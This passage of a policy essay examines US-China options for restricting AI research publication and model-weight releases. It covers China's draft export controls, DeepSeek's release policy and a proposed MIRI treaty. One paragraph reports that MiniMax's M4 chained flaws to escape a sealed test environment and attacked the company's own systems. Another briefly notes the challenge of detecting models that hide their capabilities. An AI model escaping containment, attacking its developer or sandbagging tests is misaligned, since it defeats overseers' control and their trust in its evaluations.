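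The lack of new papers also alerted a Soviet physicist to the secret research. Georgy Flyorov, then serving as an air force lieutenant, visited a university library in early 1942 to see how foreign scientists had responded to his discovery about uranium. He found that the leading American scientists were no longer publishing on fission in the journals. He concluded that their work had become secret and wrote to Stalin in April, urging him to build a bomb. Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on the bomb project there, so his letter was at most one reason the Soviet programme restarted.

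Chinese labs already know that Western companies hide their best methods, so they would learn little from a general rule but much more from a ban on one narrow subject. If every American lab stopped publishing papers on a particular training method in the same month, a Chinese lab would know to investigate that method. Governments could reduce this risk by restricting a broad field, but that would also hold back more harmless research.

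### China's draft export controls

China may be starting to restrict its own releases. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, along with tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. American models such as Claude Mythos had added to the officials' concern.

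On 16 October, China's ministries of commerce and science published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says China would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26.

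*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports details from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. China would ban exports of large models trained on what it calls "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. It would also ban exports of AI agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Large models would fall under the controls if they took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, had more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the ten most capable in the world.

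The size limit would affect open models sooner than the compute limit. PBS News reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's largest Qwen3.8 model both exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, which is under the size limit, and its main training took about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the compute limit, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. A lab could stay below both limits by training a smaller model for longer, though the ranking might still catch it.

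The draft has large exceptions. Customers abroad could still use a restricted model through a website, an app or an API, which lets software send questions to a hosted model. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that companies would get simpler licensing to export open-source technology. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt.

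That last exception resembles the American exclusion for published work, and it leaves the same doubt about new work. Nobody would need permission to download Kimi K3 again, but a new model is not public until Moonshot releases it. The simpler licensing suggests Beijing wants a chance to check such models first. American law has no comparable check on a company that plans to publish its weights.

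Beijing has used this power lightly so far. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers on 16 October, before the rules were final. Six days later, Yuyuan Tantian said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad. Neither company immediately confirmed this. Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final list by early December.

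Even in its final form, the list would make China only a partial partner in restriction. The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and gives the example of AI that writes and alters malicious code. Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times also want to stop core technologies from leaving the country. A foreign government that wants fewer dangerous models in circulation shares the ministry's aim, but the analysts want the same national advantage that American supporters of secrecy seek. China also wrote the draft alone and can relax it without other countries' agreement.

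### MiniMax and DeepSeek put conditions on weights

In the first week of December, two Chinese companies went further than the draft required. MiniMax launched M4, a model with 2.74 trillion parameters, on 3 December without releasing its weights. TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, an entry in a software directory, says the company will release the weights after internal and outside safety tests, which it hopes to finish within weeks.

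MiniMax had reason to wait. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that the company said M4 had broken published encryption schemes with no publicly known breaks and had combined several flaws to escape from a sealed test environment. M4 had also attacked MiniMax's own systems, which led the company to strengthen them. MiniMax restricted some of these abilities in the public version and will offer them separately to a few approved Chinese research institutions.

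This works like the defender-first window in Commey's model, but only for Chinese defenders. If the weights came out after six weeks, Commey's baseline rates would give defenders about a 24% chance of protecting themselves before attackers had an equivalent model. American companies have also given selected organisations early access to their best hacking models. A hospital in a third country may not get early access from either side, and each government may suspect that the other side's chosen institutions are preparing attacks.

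MiniMax was less cautious about its methods. Its launch post explained that M4 needs a quarter as much attention memory per token as the previous version. M4 moves most of that memory from the chip's scarce fast memory to ordinary solid-state drives, and predicts which parts it will need so that loading them causes no delay. The company also said that it used the equivalent of 20% of its initial training compute for reinforcement learning. A rival short of chips could use all of this, so the delay in releasing M4's weights is not evidence that Chinese labs will stop publishing methods.

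DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy on the evening of M4's launch. The policy sorts each new model into one of three levels, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

| Level | How the model compares with others | What DeepSeek requires before releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open model | Ordinary safety evaluation |
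| L2 | At least equal to the best open model, but below the frontier | Further analysis of the danger, and committee approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the frontier models | Proof of an ample safety margin, and committee approval |

DeepSeek said that before it releases a model, it would test it without the filters that protect its hosted service, since those filters don't come with the weights. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that the company's ethics committee has at least seven members, mostly DeepSeek managers and staff. It may invite outside experts but doesn't have to.

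The document was gone from DeepSeek's website by the next day. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, describes the document using copies that readers had saved. DeepSeek may have withdrawn the policy or only be revising it, so the policy is weak evidence of what the company will do.

If DeepSeek does apply the policy, other labs' releases will affect how strict it is. Suppose the best open model scores 30 on a hacking test and the best closed one scores 60. A DeepSeek model that scores 40 is at L2. If Moonshot then releases an open model that scores 45, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 and needs only the ordinary evaluation. That is reasonable for one company, because the model's marginal risk has fallen. But if every lab had this rule, a single lab without it could loosen the restrictions on all the others.

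### Openness and security in Chinese debate

Chinese leaders have endorsed both openness and control. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing" and to "ensure security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. The phrase about open source dates from 2017, before large language models existed, so it isn't a considered judgment that frontier weights are safe to release.

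Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end open releases, because the most capable models need expensive hardware and the Chinese government already checks internet users' identities and monitors their posts. He thinks a cyberattack on Chinese interests is more likely to change officials' minds. The government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so he infers that it did not consider their risks unacceptable. It may find the risks of M4's reported abilities harder to accept.

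Other Chinese commentators worry about how the United States uses security arguments. Xiao, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote that such arguments could become "tools of exclusion" (*US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, April 2026). Xiao fears that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google will come to decide which countries may use advanced AI, leaving poorer ones dependent on these companies.

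Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Ma, who was writing for a state-run newspaper, that the new company rules mean "stricter release thresholds" and that the companies are not abandoning open source. The article also criticises Anthropic's chief executive for saying that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that includes China. Liu said such arguments turn security into a tool of rivalry. Beijing is therefore likely to resist if Western governments present a limit on releases as a way to preserve their lead.

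### A draft treaty that bans research

The most demanding proposal would have the United States and China stop the research as well as its publication. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Barnett and two colleagues at MIRI propose a treaty led by the two countries. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Labs had already exceeded the 10²⁴ limit in 2025 with DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model.

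The treaty would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at all intellectual work) or makes violations harder to detect. The ban could later extend to other approaches to AI. Work on specific applications such as self-driving cars would remain legal. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but think a limit on compute would fail without research restrictions.

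They give three reasons. First, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability about threefold a year, so after five years a run of 10²⁴ operations could do what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ today. Second, a single discovery can produce a sudden jump, and they cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Third, a different approach might need far less compute than current methods.

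Gundlach and colleagues' findings weaken the first of these arguments. They found that most measured progress came from methods that help much more at large scale. If that continues, a limit on compute would also limit the gains from new algorithms, and the threshold would not have to fall by two-thirds each year.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They estimate that if both countries paused without anyone else, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up. They want the coalition to bring in other countries by offering access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, imposing sanctions. They acknowledge that neither government is ready to sign the treaty, and that the United States would give up its lead by signing.

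### Why ideas are harder to monitor than chips

Frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips, which only a few companies can make. The treaty would have governments trace these chips from the factory and allow no more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites. A large data centre also uses enough electricity to attract attention.

Algorithmic secrets have no supply chain, and researchers can often discover them with little compute. Keller Jordan's contest, which produced the Muon optimizer, for example, used a model with 124 million parameters. Training it on 10 billion tokens would take about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a thousandth of the level at which the treaty's monitoring begins.

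Under the treaty, governments would therefore monitor the people with the skills to contribute to the banned research. Scher and colleagues think there are only thousands or tens of thousands of them. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research.

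Whistleblowers are much more likely to expose a large project than a small one. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* people reports it that year is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is more than 99.9% for a hidden data centre with 500 staff but under 10% for a team of five working on an algorithm.

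Interviews would produce many false alarms. Suppose 20 of 20,000 researchers are doing banned work, and interviews catch half of them but also wrongly flag 2% of everyone else. Investigators would then have 10 real cases among about 410 suspects. They could question each one further, but some researchers would avoid legal work that looked suspicious.

Checking the methods used in training runs is more promising. A country that secretly discovered a better method would risk exposure by using it in a monitored run. It could still save the method until it left the treaty, and its rivals could not know how many such methods it had.

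A ban on publication is much easier to monitor than a ban on research, because published papers and models are visible to everyone. Each country could see at once that the other had broken the agreement, although by then nobody could take the material back. But neither could see what the other did with unpublished work. American officials would have to infer, as Flyorov did about American physicists, whether a Chinese lab that had gone silent had stopped working on a dangerous method or was making rapid progress with it.

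### Release thresholds and shared delays

Governments could agree more narrowly to withhold a model's weights only when it can do something specified as dangerous. Unlike DeepSeek's levels, the limit should be fixed, so that one lab's release cannot relax it for everyone. For example, they might withhold any model that completes UK AISI's simulated corporate attack in at least half of its attempts. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, so Moonshot could still have released it, but would have to withhold a much stronger successor.

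Under this agreement, neither country would have to reveal a training method, and each could see whether the other had released a model. They would still have to agree on who runs the tests before release and find ways to detect a model that hides what it can do. DeepSeek's policy refers to a risk framework from two Chinese organisations, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Negotiators could start by comparing the framework's limits with those in Western companies' policies.

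Labs might instead agree on a delay. Suppose three labs reach the same hacking ability in January, March and April, and each agrees to wait six months before releasing weights. Criminals then first get an open model with that ability in July. If the second lab refuses to wait, they get one in March, and the other labs' delays no longer keep the ability from them. If only the third refuses, they get one in April. A delay would therefore have to cover every lab close to the frontier, including those in countries not included in the negotiations.

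Shared delays could cover methods too, and the added-rates example suggests that they need not be long. A technique took 1.5 months on average to reach a Chinese lab with all five routes open, and 4.8 months if Western and Chinese papers both ended. Suppose both sides hold papers for six months and then publish them, and the papers then spread techniques at their original rates. The average wait is 3.9 months, so the delay adds about 70% as much time as permanent secrecy would. Most techniques reach a Chinese lab by another route within six months, so keeping the papers secret for longer gains little. Scientists would still be able to read everything within half a year.

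Like that example's other results, these figures depend on invented rates, and they show only how a delay affects one Chinese lab. By the reasoning in the two-player example, the West would lose the use of new Chinese methods during the same six months.

Companies have begun to delay some work voluntarily. 刘 reports that OpenAI said in November that it had paused training of an internal model to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January. Anthropic's chief executive also suggested a speed limit on AI that helps to build its successors. A company has more to lose from delaying training than from delaying a release if its competitors carry on, because only a training delay slows its own progress. 刘 notes that nobody yet knows whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with profits.

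### Limits among allies

The United States could coordinate more easily with its allies than with China. It already coordinates export controls with allies such as Britain and France through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries established in 1996 that includes Russia but not China. Members decide by consensus, so Russia can block changes. The arrangement's technology controls also exempt published information and basic scientific research, so limiting papers would require members to change that exemption or make a separate agreement.

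If allied countries also limited the publication of methods, they would add a little to the delay from an American limit. Suppose a quarter of the flow through Western papers in the added-rates example comes from countries other than the United States. A technique then takes 2.4 months on average to reach a Chinese lab if only American labs stop publishing, and 3 months if allied labs stop too. Each allied country would accept harm to its own science for 18 more days of delay, and countries with few frontier companies would get little of the commercial benefit.

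Allies would also want to keep reading one another's work. They could share it within a closed network of approved labs, as wartime contractors shared secret patents. The American government weakened its allies' confidence in such arrangements in June 2026, when it cut off their access to Anthropic's models without warning. France might reasonably ask what its labs would get in return for withholding Mistral's papers, and how long it could count on that arrangement.

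An allied agreement to withhold weights would give defenders time to prepare only until a Chinese lab released an equivalent model. The allies would need Beijing's cooperation to extend that period.

### The US-China talks

The United States and China had reached only modest agreements on AI by the autumn of 2026. They had earlier agreed to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons. In September, according to AsiaOne, they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. PBS News says the channel covers incidents that could threaten national security. As reported, neither the dialogue nor the channel limits AI research, the publication of papers or the release of model weights.

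These steps most resemble the first stage of MIRI's plan, which would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and only later restrict training and research. An incident channel doesn't require either country to give up a lead or reveal a method. It would be useful even if both kept publishing, since each could warn the other when criminals had used an open model to attack hospitals or power grids.

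Chinese and American officials could also use the channel to warn each other about a model's abilities before its weights come out. For example, Chinese officials could tell their American counterparts if MiniMax finds that M4 can break an encryption scheme that foreign banks use. John Quelch of Duke Kunshan University, a joint Chinese-American institution, told Ma that the two countries could cooperate on testing models and on technical standards, both of which an agreed release threshold would need.

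A government that warns its rival about a flaw also reveals that its models can find such flaws, and the rival may respond by speeding up its own AI development. The government may also prefer to keep the flaw for its own spies. The two countries could start with warnings about abilities that open models already have, since these reveal little, and see whether each side passes on what it learns.
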